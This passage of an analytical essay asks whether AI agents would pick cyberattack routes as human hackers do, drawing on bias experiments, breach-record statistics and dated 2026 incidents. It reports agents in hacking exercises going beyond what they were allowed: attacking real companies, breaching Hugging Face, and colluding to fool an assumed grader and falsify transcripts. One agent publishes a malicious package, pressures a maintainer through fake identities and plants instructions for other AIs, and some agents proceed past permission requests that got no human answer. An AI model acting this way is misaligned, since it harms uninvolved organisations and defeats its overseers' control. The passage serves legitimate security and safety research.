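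Participants who faced no lures aimed 67.8% of their commands at machines on the path, compared with 49.5% in the later round with lures. They also got further into the network, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.0495), and most participants never got past the second of twelve stages. Some lures had no clear effect. The misleading account names, for example, did not measurably change how often people tried administrator accounts. The control network also had no lures, rather than equally tempting ones unrelated to any bias, so the results cannot separate bias from ordinary distraction.

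An experiment on base rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common something is, bears more directly on which flaws attackers prefer. In *Exploiting Base Rate Neglect to Disrupt and Distract Cyber Attackers*, Bhat, Gutzwiller and colleagues (2026) gave 33 skilled attackers a choice of two servers that both looked recently updated. One had a flaw in recent software. The other had a flaw in software too old to belong on an updated server, which should have made attackers suspect a trap. Bhat and colleagues report that participants neglected the base rate and performed significantly worse when the server with the old software also held about 20 tempting files. However, both versions of the test included that server, so the drop in performance mainly measures the effect of the files. If attackers do choose old flaws out of habit, the preference for known flaws in the human record may be partly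 a mistake.

A choice that saves effort can look like bias. In *Discovering Cognitive Biases in Cyber Attackers' Network Exploitation Activities*, Aggarwal, Venkatesan and colleagues (2024) gave six participants a choice between a reliable tool that took work to set up and a ready-made script that rarely worked. The participants chose the script about 77% of the time, which Aggarwal and colleagues attribute to availability bias, a preference for whatever comes easily to mind. But suppose the tool takes 30 minutes and always works, while the script takes two minutes and works one time in ten. Running the script until it works would take 20 minutes on average, so the script is the better choice. An AI that could set up the tool in five minutes should choose the tool, so the two attackers could choose differently without either making a mistake.

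*Rethinking decision making in cybersecurity* (Schaltegger et al., 2024) argues more generally that simple rules of thumb are more economical than complex strategies in uncertain environments, and sometimes more accurate.

Some evidence suggests that temperament matters too. In *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics*, Kim, Carney and colleagues (2025) compared 33 GAMBiT participants' psychological test scores with the techniques they used. A score one standard deviation higher on a test of reflective thinking was associated with 2.3 times as much movement between machines, relative to reconnaissance. Expertise and the planted lures were not significant predictors. If this holds up, the human record partly reflects the personalities of people who become hackers. But the study is fragile, because it excluded another 31 participants and the counts varied far more than its statistical model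 assumed. Such extra variation normally makes results look more certain than they are, although Kim and colleagues argue that it makes their tests more cautious.

A larger limitation is that these experiments begin after the attacker has entered the network, or give everyone the same starting point. The Tularosa instructions told participants that they already had a foothold in the network. The experiments therefore cannot show that people mistakenly prefer direct entry to compromising a supplier. Red teamers also don't risk prison, and they may differ from criminals in other ways. Hacking competitions offer larger samples, but their leaderboards and team dynamics may distort behavior, a criticism discussed in *Evidence of Cognitive Biases in Capture-the-Flag Cybersecurity Competitions* (2025).

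Whether language models share these biases is uncertain, and the best-known tests use puzzles and dilemmas rather than hacking. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models but disappeared in ChatGPT*, gave models trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. As models grew larger, they chose that answer more often, but the ChatGPT models mostly answered correctly. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that models favored inaction over action more strongly than people did. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

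Developers have since replaced all of these models, but the results suggest that a human bias can disappear between generations of AI and that models can have biases of their own. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, for example, they repeated actions that had already succeeded. To predict an AI's choices, an analyst would therefore have to remove human errors from the record and add the AI's errors, which are largely unmeasured.

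### Attacks that nobody found

An attack enters the human record only if somebody finds it, investigates it and publishes the result. If attacks by one route are harder to find, that route will look rarer than it is.

Suppose attackers carry out 1,000 successful operations in a year, 800 by direct entry and 200 through suppliers. If half of the direct attacks enter the record but only a tenth of the supplier attacks do, the record contains 400 direct attacks and 20 supplier attacks. Supplier attacks make up 20% of the real operations but only 4.8% of the recorded ones, which is close to Mandiant's 5% for third-party compromise.

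An analyst who sees only the record has to work backwards:

true ratio of supplier to direct attacks = recorded ratio ÷ relative visibility

Relative visibility is the chance that a supplier attack enters the record, divided by the same chance for a direct attack. In the example it is 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or one fifth. The same 420 recorded attacks are consistent with very different realities:

| Relative visibility of supplier attacks | True share of supplier attacks |
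|---|---|
| Twice that of direct attacks | 2.4% |
| The same | 4.8% |
| Half | 9.1% |
| One fifth | 20% |
| One twentieth | 50% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, because measuring visibility requires knowing about the attacks missing from the record. A tampered update is hard to notice because it comes from a trusted company, but a supplier attack that reaches many customers gives many people a chance to notice it. If each of 50 customers independently has a 5% chance of discovering the attack, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The record may therefore include most of the largest supplier attacks and miss many of the small, targeted ones. This makes it less certain that supplier compromise is rare (pattern 2), but it doesn't show that such attacks are common.

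Experiments can reveal some of what ordinary monitoring misses. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues ran the recorded Tularosa traffic through a standard intrusion-detection program, and they acknowledge that its alerts leave out some attacks by the more skilled or stealthy participants. A record built from such alerts would understate how active such attackers were.

The other patterns have similar problems. Defenders write detection rules for methods they already know, so they are more likely to catch an attacker who uses stolen logins and published exploits than one who invents a new method (pattern 1). Investigators often recognise a group by its methods, as Mandiant did when it connected the Oracle attacks to FIN11. A group that changed its methods completely might look like a new group, so the record probably overstates how much attackers reuse what works (pattern 4).

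The error is probably in the opposite direction for the long, quiet stays of espionage groups (pattern 5). Mandiant's median dwell time covers only intrusions that someone eventually discovered. It excludes spies who are still hidden, so the true median may be considerably longer.

Failed attempts are missing too, because Verizon counts confirmed breaches. A route that attackers often try but seldom succeed with will therefore look unpopular. If attackers tried supplier compromise as often as direct entry but succeeded a quarter as often, Verizon would count four times as many direct break-ins as supplier compromises. It would be wrong to read this as a preference, and an AI with a better success rate could produce very different figures even if it tried each route as often as humans do.

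### Planning for any possible attack

A defender can avoid these problems by not trying to predict the attacker's choice. Computer scientists often take this approach when they design secure communication. In *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (1983), Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described an attacker who can read, block and alter any message on a network and take part as an ordinary user, but can't break the encryption. A protocol, or set of rules for exchanging messages, is secure only if no combination of the permitted moves gives the attacker the secret.

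In one of their examples, a sender encrypts a secret so that only the receiver can read it, and puts her name on the outside of the message. The receiver decrypts the secret, encrypts it again for the person named on the outside and sends it back as confirmation. An attacker who intercepts the first message can replace the sender's name with his and pass it on. The receiver then sends back the secret in a form the attacker can read. The protocol is insecure because this attack is possible, whether or not anyone has tried it or would want to.

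Closing every possible route is an appealing defense against AI attackers because we don't know their goals or habits. A defender who has done this doesn't need to predict which route an AI would choose.

But Dolev and Yao's attacker has only a few kinds of move, which the designer can list in advance. Someone attacking a company network can look for flaws in any program, deceive any employee or break in through any supplier, and nobody can list all the possibilities. Even Dolev and Yao had to assume limits on what their attacker could do, and it is hard to know what limits to assume for a future AI.

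Defenders also have limited budgets, and many already struggle to patch the flaws that attackers are known to use. Telling them to prepare for every possible attack doesn't help them decide what to fix first.

Worst-case planning makes more sense for a system like nuclear command, where a single successful attack would be intolerable and the owner has the resources to close even unlikely routes. Most organisations have to rank the routes, but they can do so by how little effort each would take for any attacker and how much damage it would allow, rather than by how often people have used it. On that basis, a leaked administrator password should come before a flaw that nobody has found yet, even if the next attacker is an AI that doesn't behave like a human hacker.

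## The case for studying AI agents' own attacks

The first two views start from human attackers and disagree about how much to infer from them. Since 2026, AI agents have broken into real networks that nobody asked them to attack, so analysts can now study those attacks too. People who hold the third view would rather study a few of these than thousands of attacks chosen by humans.

The AI cases also come with better records. Investigators of a human break-in see what the attacker did on the victim's machines but little of what came before. The developer of an AI agent usually has a transcript of the commands the agent ran and the reasoning it wrote out between them, so investigators can also see failed attempts and routes the agent considered but dropped. Transcripts also reveal break-ins that the victims missed, which the human record leaves out. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its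 models had got into three organisations' systems during tests. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed.

People gave the agents their tasks, which were all hacking exercises. But nobody told the agents to attack outsiders, so the agents chose those victims and how to reach them.

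### From a test to Hugging Face

The largest case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, the agent had to use a named flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data called a flag. An estimated 30–40% of the exercises were impossible because the named flaw could not be used to get the flag.

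Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. The three work at METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, and OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' messages to one another. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to share messages, and within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, an agent could then have submitted its flag and passed. But the agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that an automated grader would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the named flaw. OpenAI was not running such a check, but the agents' attempts to fool it led to the attack on Hugging Face.

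Wijk and colleagues list in a table three broad plans that the agents considered: replacing the program they had to attack with a weakened version, falsifying their transcripts, or interfering with the grading. The replacement plan resembled supply-chain compromise, with OpenAI's internal store of software packages as the supplier. Agents built weakened versions of many programs and got them into the store's cache so that the test environment would fetch them. Wijk and colleagues never saw this plan succeed.

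Some agents agreed to crash the programs they had been told to attack in order to force a fresh download. If the plan failed, they would almost certainly fail their own exercises. Other agents recruited volunteers and pressured those with little of their budget left. One volunteer tried to delay for two hours, and appears to have gone ahead after another agent argued that the result would help hundreds of others. Such sacrifices may be evidence of how an AI weighs risk, but here the group mainly learned from them which plans did not work.

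The agents turned to Hugging Face for information. On 9 July the agent that had started the message board noticed a restricted dataset there, containing another model's attempts at a similar set of exercises, and asked whether anyone had a login. The next morning a second agent found two working credentials that someone had left exposed on the internet. Agents also tried to open their own accounts and asked for access to private datasets. They got a few approvals, but Hugging Face rejected some of the agents as bots.

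The agents had reached the internet by exploiting weaknesses in systems connected to their test environment. Early on 11 July, the agent that had found the credentials uploaded a malicious dataset, which made a Hugging Face server return files that it should have kept private. Until then, about 20% of the agents on the message board had been taking part. After another agent reproduced the trick and posted it, participation rose to over 90% of the 533 agents active in that period. About eleven hours later, an agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and by the following morning the group had reached private databases and code.

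This was direct exploitation, because the flaw was in Hugging Face's own system for processing datasets, although stolen credentials helped before and after. The agents do not seem to have used Hugging Face to reach its users. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets and says the company's published software was clean. Yet Hugging Face supplies models and data to many developers, and the agent that found the exposed credentials noted that they allowed changes to several accounts. A human gang that wanted as many victims as possible might have tried to plant something malicious. These agents were trying to find out how their exercises would be graded, and more victims would not have helped them do that.

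Investigators disagree about that goal. In its later timeline, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face treats the intrusion as an attempt to reach the solutions to the exercises. Wijk and colleagues conclude that learning about the grader mattered more, since many agents were already sure that their exercises had no solution. Their account is probably more accurate, because they could read the agents' messages and reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer the goal from what the agents did. Analysts of human attacks nearly always have to infer goals from actions too.

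Counting the roughly 700 participants as 700 separate choices would also be wrong. Most joined after reading that the method worked, which suggests that agents respond to a higher chance of success. But more and more other agents were taking part at the same time, and one researcher told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations. Either could explain much of the increase.

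### Attempts to go through suppliers

Two weeks later, AI agents at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests AI models, tried to reach their goal through other people's software. Their task was to break into simulated networks. AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions outside the task, in 10 of 122 runs between 25 and 28 July.

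In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's models, tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, but a maintainer has to approve it. The agent researched the maintainers and created several fake identities to press one of them for approval. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also sent files directly to people to get them or their AI coding tools to run the files. Agents also hid instructions where other AI systems might pick them up. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

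The 19 actions came mostly from one agent's sustained effort, so the number of runs is a better measure than the number of actions. On that measure the models differed a great deal:

| Model | Runs with unsanctioned actions | All runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 | 43 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 1 | 35 | 3% |
| Five other models | 0 | 44 | 0% |

The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them.

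AISI thinks the task's difficulty was part of the cause. In several runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it had to leave the permitted network to succeed. An attacker who thinks the direct route is closed will look for another, whatever it would otherwise prefer. But in some runs, agents went outside the task even though they had the instructions they needed to solve it. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet and the missing filters. Those conditions may explain why the agents attacked somebody, but not why one of them spent so much effort on an open-source project.

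Mythos 5 also chose a supplier route in one of Anthropic's own tests, and this time the attack reached real machines. Anthropic published a detailed assessment in September 2026. The model had to retrieve a flag from a fictional company. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. The model read in a document that one of the company's users regularly installed a certain Python package. Nobody had yet registered the package's name on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Mythos 5 decided to register the name, publish malicious code under it and wait for the user to install it.

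The model made this decision within its first 70 actions but published the package only after about 1,400. In between, it tried many email providers, because PyPI requires an email address, and searched for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but by then fifteen outside machines had installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into the company's live database.

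The exercise had pointed Mythos 5 toward attacking suppliers, so its choice of that route may not show a strong preference for it. Anthropic isn't sure whether the document was a planted clue to the intended solution. If it was, the choice shows mainly that the model could follow a clue. The model's persistence is more informative. It stayed with one plan through more than 1,300 actions of failed registrations. Many human attackers would probably have looked for something easier by then, although the model may not have known of an easier option.

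### Direct attacks on real companies

In Anthropic's other incidents, the models attacked their victims directly. One exercise used a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. It recognised the company was real but assumed the exercise allowed the attack.

The other case Anthropic has studied closely began when a target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, while an unreleased research model was still working on it. The model went looking for the missing machine and found its way onto the internet. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. It then scanned nearby addresses and mistook the machines there for other contestants' targets. It used access tokens and passwords to get into the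 systems of uninvolved organisations, and stopped only when it recognised the name of a real company. In a fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

These cases fit the human habit of using a working login when one is available. They also show that an AI can pick victims for reasons no thief or spy would have, such as a shared name or a neighbouring address. A company that judged its risk by how attractive it was to criminals would not have expected either attack.

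Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. This suggests that such attacks are rare, but it is weaker evidence about how often a model attacks when it has the chance, because few of those transcripts probably involved both a hacking task and an open internet connection.

The detailed account of these incidents still comes from Anthropic. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic has commissioned METR to investigate all four, with wide access to transcripts and staff over an initial eight weeks. METR has since published other work on Anthropic that does not cover the break-ins. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied on a single Anthropic document. A METR report of 5 November deals with AI research inside the company and is separate from the investigation of the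 hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Anthropic has an obvious interest in how its models appear, but its September assessment is harsher on them than its first statement was.

### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

Incidents are hard to compare because their circumstances differ. A simulation can repeat the same situation hundreds of times. AISI built one to test GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Other AI models simulated the internet, including the people on it, so no attack could reach anyone real.

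Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that AISI used difficult challenges on which earlier attempts had failed, and made internet access appear to be available by chance. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that Astra received a summary of the failed attempts. Astra then proposed an attack on a target outside the test, found a suitable piece of third-party software and wrote malicious code for it. It first submitted harmless changes to win the reviewer's trust, and it posted supportive comments from fake accounts.

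According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), 29.2% of Astra's runs included a completed supply-chain attack. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never completed one. OpenAI's system card, the document that describes the tests of a new model, gives lower figures from AISI's work. The various rates are easy to confuse:

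| Test | What counts as a case | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, live internet | Any unsanctioned action by any of seven models | 10 of 122 runs | 8.2% |
| AISI, simulation | A completed supply-chain attack by Astra | – | 29.2% |
| System card, instructions silent about internet access | Astra pursuing attacks on outside projects | 60 of 499 runs | 12.0% |
| System card, instructions forbidding internet access | The same | 2 of 500 runs | 0.4% |

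The 29.2% and the 12% cannot describe the same set of runs, because Astra pursued every attack it completed, so the share of completed attacks could not be the larger number. The two tests must have used different situations, or the same ones in different proportions. AISI selected some situations because they were likely to lead the model to go beyond its task, and a test with more of these would produce a higher rate. This is a plausible explanation for the gap, but neither Help Net Security nor Gooding confirms it. Neither figure estimates how often Astra would attack a supplier in ordinary use.

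The fall from 12% to 0.4% is the most useful comparison, since the two sets of runs differ mainly in one instruction. With about 500 runs in each set, chance is very unlikely to explain the fall. If the underlying rates are stable, the true figures are probably between 9% and 15% without the prohibition and below 1.5% with it. The supplier route took no more effort and was no less likely to work under the prohibition. Astra mostly complied with the prohibition, but a misaligned AI might not.

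Two features of the simulation make the supplier route look more attractive than it may be in reality. Astra knew that earlier attempts had failed, so it had good reason to expect direct entry to fail again. Also, an AI model played the reviewer who approved the malicious code, whereas the real maintainer in July refused it. If a simulated reviewer is too trusting, the attack is more likely to succeed, and an agent that expects this could choose the supplier for that reason alone.

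The comparison between models also does not separate willingness to attack from ability. GPT-5.5 may have completed no attacks because it did not try or because it could not finish one. OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In OpenAI's launch figures, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. This does not necessarily contradict AISI's results, because a model that is better at hacking can be more obedient when its limits are clear and still complete more attacks when its limits are unclear.

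Gooding describes behavior that fits this. In situations chosen to tempt it, Astra tried to ask for permission 81% of the time, but 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated replies. Some of its written reasoning shows it had recognized the replies as automated.

### What the agents' choices depended on

All of these agents were trying to complete a task they had been given. Anthropic found no sign in its incidents of goals beyond the exercise. The agents were misaligned in the methods they accepted, but they did not pursue a larger aim of their own. An AI that did might value quite different victims.

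The agents also had few alternatives. In one follow-up experiment, Anthropic restarted its research model from the point where the target had disappeared and added a command for ending a broken task without penalty. The model used the command every time, within four turns. In the original test, the model could only keep looking for the flag or fail, so it attacked the neighbouring machines partly because it had no acceptable way to stop.

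It is harder to establish whether the agents thought their victims were real. In July Anthropic said that its models seemed to have attacked real companies because they took them for part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that this explanation was too generous. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, and the copies judged that 79% probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted such evidence as real in about 1% of its actions.

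To test whether the model's beliefs about what was real affected its actions, Anthropic rewound the transcripts, changed one thing and let the model continue. Just before Mythos 5 committed to the malicious package, Anthropic added stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of continuations in which the model admitted the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on to act outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only a direct statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped the original plan, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out in 22% of continuations. The research model reacted much more strongly. It always backed off when Anthropic inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that the environment was real, and never did when the sentence said it was simulated.

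If an agent thinks its victim is imaginary, its attack is weak evidence of how it would treat a real one. Mythos 5's case is more worrying because its behavior hardly changed when the evidence about whether its victim was real did. But the agents' stated reasons are unreliable in any case. In the Hugging Face incident, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, though only in small tests. The researchers also had to rely on AI models to analyse most of the material.

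Small changes in wording or timing also affect what an AI agent does. When Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. A human intruder's regard for the law presumably doesn't fade so quickly. A record of attacks that depends on how recently someone mentioned the rules is an unreliable basis for prediction.

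Finally, the record covers few models, and they change quickly. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes most of that intrusion to a single unreleased research model, and Mythos 5 accounts for most of AISI's cases. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The developers' usual filters were off in the incidents at AISI and Anthropic, and Anthropic estimates that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. The rates therefore can't be applied to products on sale, though they may be more relevant to models that developers use internally with fewer restrictions.

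The newest results show that a successful attack can reveal little about which methods an AI agent prefers. AISI's Zero Energy simulation is a well-defended company network with no deliberately planted way in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the network in every completed run, inventing techniques as they went, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed each time. But *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) notes that the internet was off and that a configuration error gave the models more internal access than AISI had intended. The models could not search the web for a leaked password or approach an outside supplier. They used new methods because few old ones were available, and nobody knows which methods they would have chosen with more options.

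Despite these limits, the AI cases add evidence that the human record lacks. Agents tried exposed passwords when they found them, much as people do. They also targeted software suppliers within hours or days, usually after concluding that the direct route was closed or reading something that pointed to a supplier. This suggests that agents take whichever route seems open, and that the rarity of supplier compromise among human hackers is weak evidence that it will be rare among AI agents. It does not show that agents prefer suppliers when both routes are available.

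### An experiment to measure preferences

Researchers could test this directly by giving agents a real choice of attack routes and varying the conditions. Anthropic's rewound transcripts are a good model because Anthropic changed one cue and kept the rest the same, but those cues concerned whether the situation was real and whether the agent had permission. An experiment on routes would have to vary the resources each route requires, the risk of detection and the agent's goal.

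Suppose researchers build five simulated companies that share a software supplier, all on an isolated network. An agent has to retrieve files, and it can use a leaked login, exploit an unpatched flaw, try to deceive an employee, or go through the supplier's update system. The rules allow every route, because otherwise the experiment would measure obedience, as the comparison between 12% and 0.4% did.

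The researchers would first assign agents to each route and record how often they succeed and how many actions they need. Nobody has these numbers for human groups. The researchers could also ask the agents to estimate them, because an agent chooses according to what it expects. New agents would then choose their own routes in different versions of the test. For example, the supplier attack could take 50 or 500 actions, its chance of detection could be 5% or 40%, and the goal could require files from one company or all five. The researchers would run all eight combinations of these settings.

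The invented results below illustrate why this would help. All three agents choose the supplier 10% of the time in the starting version, so an observer who saw only that version could not tell the agents apart.

| Invented agent | Starting version | Supplier attack made cheaper | Supplier attack made harder to detect | Goal changed to all five companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited mainly by effort | 10% | 60% | 12% | 15% |
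| Limited mainly by detection | 10% | 11% | 55% | 14% |
| Limited mainly by its goal | 10% | 13% | 10% | 70% |

With 100 runs of each combination, every comparison of two settings would have 400 runs on each side, enough to estimate a difference to within about seven percentage points. Running all eight combinations would also reveal terms that matter only together. For example, the invented espionage group in the first section switched to the supplier only when that attack became both cheaper and more reliable. Researchers who changed one term at a time would have concluded that neither mattered.

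The same method can put a number on detection loss. Take two routes that reach the same files with the same chance of success. The quick one takes 10 actions and has a 30% chance of detection. The quiet one has a 10% chance, and the researchers gradually make it longer. If L is the detection loss measured in actions, an agent should choose the quiet route as long as

length of quiet route + 0.1 × L < 10 + 0.3 × L

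which means as long as the extra length is less than 0.2 × L. If agents give up on the quiet route when it takes more than 30 actions, they are willing to spend 20 extra actions to avoid a 20-point risk, so L is 20 ÷ 0.2 = 100 actions. An agent that did not care about detection would switch as soon as the quiet route was the longer one.

For this to work, detection must have a consequence that the agent believes in, such as losing access to later tasks. The consequence must also come after the agent has the files. If detection ended the attack early, a higher risk of detection would also lower the chance of success, so two terms would change at once.

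The researchers would need to vary the wording of the instructions and the order in which agents learn about the routes, since either could affect the result. Agents should work alone in most runs, because a group that shares messages may effectively make only one choice. A separate set of runs could let them communicate.

The hardest problem is that agents may notice they are in a test. Gooding reports that Apollo Research, which checks models for deception, found that a suspicion of being tested appeared in 41% of Astra's samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at a higher one. Researchers could give an agent the same choices in a plain simulation and a realistic one and compare the routes it prefers. If they match, the results are more likely to hold outside the laboratory, though an agent that recognised both as tests could also behave the same way in each.

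Researchers would still be assigning the goals. They could learn that an agent told to reach all five companies prefers to attack the supplier, but not whether a misaligned AI would want to reach all five.

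## Whether cheap, parallel labour changes the preferred route

AI agents can do a great deal of skilled work for little money, and many copies can work at once. If human groups mostly leave suppliers alone because attacking them takes months of work, AI attackers might not. But cheap labour also makes direct entry cheaper, so the effect on an AI attacker's choice depends on which route it helps more.

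### How labour shapes human attackers' choices

Human attackers use very few of the flaws available to them. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) cites estimates that web attackers exploit about 100 of the 50,000 flaws in public databases, and explains this with a model of an attacker who avoids unnecessary work.

In the model, the attacker pays a large fixed cost to develop an exploit, the code that takes advantage of a flaw. Using the exploit on one more machine then costs almost nothing, but the income from it shrinks as owners patch their machines. The attacker could develop another exploit at any time, but should put it off as long as

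C / (r × N) > δ / (λ + δ) × (extra share of machines)

C is the cost of the new exploit, N is the number of target machines and r is the income from each, so the attacker would earn r × N by controlling all of them. The attacker's impatience is δ, and the speed at which owners patch is λ. The extra share is the proportion of machines that only the new exploit would open.

Suppose a new exploit costs $10,000, controlling every machine would bring in $1 million, and δ / (λ + δ) is 0.05 (these numbers are invented). The left side is 0.01, so the attacker should wait unless the new exploit opens at least an additional 20% of the machines. If the exploit cost $1,000, 2% would be enough. An exploit for a second flaw in the same version of a program opens no extra machines, so it isn't worth developing at either price.

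Allodi and colleagues therefore predicted that attackers would use one exploit per software version, prefer flaws that are simple to exploit, and wait more than 100 days before replacing an exploit. They tested these predictions on records from the antivirus company Symantec that covered more than a million computers for up to three years. Each of the 2.3 million observations paired two attacks on similar machines and recorded which flaws the attackers targeted and how many days apart the attacks occurred.

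In every category of software, the most common pair of attacks used the same flaw twice. Even when the attacks were 1,000 days apart, about 20% of pairs still involved the same exploit. The prediction of one exploit per version held for browser plugins and office programs, was unclear for servers, and at first seemed to fail for Internet Explorer. A single pair of flaws caused that apparent failure. The exploit for one was nearly a copy of the exploit for the other, with the variables renamed, so the second took almost no work. This is only one case, but we would expect more like it if AI made exploits very easy to write.

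The data fit other explanations too. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that few people may have the skill to write exploits, or that attackers may struggle to find sellers. An AI that writes its own exploits would avoid both problems, so the prediction for AI is similar in each case. The age and scope of the data are more serious limits. The researchers collected the records in 2013, and the model describes criminals who attack large numbers of ordinary computers, not state groups.

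*Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (Allodi, 2018) provides more direct evidence that attackers respond to cost. Allodi infiltrated a Russian market for hacking tools and compared its prices with Symantec's records of attacks. When the price of an exploit doubled, the odds that attackers used it on a large scale fell by half. This is a correlation from one market, and price also depends on an exploit's age. Allodi also warns that attackers who target a particular victim adapt their exploits to it, so the market is weak evidence of how much labour limits an espionage group.

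### How far AI has lowered the cost

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports the most realistic comparison of people and AI agents, conducted on a university network of about 8,000 machines. Ten professional penetration testers and several AI agents had the same task of finding ways to break in. The study compared about ten hours of work and scored each flaw on its severity and the skill needed to find and exploit it.

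The researchers ran two versions of ARTEMIS, their own system, in which one AI model directs others. The better version came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten people. It cost $59 an hour in 2025, about the same as the $60 that an average American penetration tester earns. A cheaper version cost $18 an hour but came seventh, behind half of the people.

ARTEMIS had the advantage of working in parallel. When a scan turned up something interesting, it sent another agent to investigate and carried on, with up to eight agents active at once. One human tester noticed a vulnerable server and never went back to it. But the agents also reported more flaws that weren't real, and the university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked. The rules banned phishing and attacks on outside vendors, so the study measured savings only for direct entry.

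AI agents can now be much cheaper than human testers, at least on practice networks. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 attacked a deliberately vulnerable network for $112. A junior tester charging $150 an hour would cost an estimated $1,200–2,400, or 10 to 21 times as much. At the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues used, the tester would cost only 4 to 9 times as much. *PentestChain* (Dunsin and Ghanem, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that human labour would cost about 2.8 times as much as a GPT-4 agent for exploiting known flaws.

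The price of a successful attack leaves out the failed attempts, which make up most of the cost. In tests described in *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026), an agent running GPT-5.5 spent an average of $0.44 on each task it solved and $3.47 on each task it failed. At those prices, an attacker who succeeded one time in ten would pay about $32 per success. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem at Anthropic in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. The run that found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. All thousand runs together cost almost $20,000, though they also produced several dozen other findings.

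The largest savings are in exploit development, which is the fixed cost in the work-averse model. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Mythos Preview 21 Windows security patches and asked it to work out how to exploit the flaws the patches fixed. It built eight working exploits for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. The researchers, who also work at Anthropic, write that such work used to take experts weeks, but that attackers still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

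AI models have since become better at attacking real systems, where success can depend on finding a new flaw. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's successful runs also cost much less, assuming the same price per unit of text for both models. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group.

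### What one espionage group did with cheap labour

The espionage group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 had much of this labour available for real attacks. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group worked for the Chinese state. Its operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. Claude then did 80–90% of the tactical work, making several requests per second at its peak.

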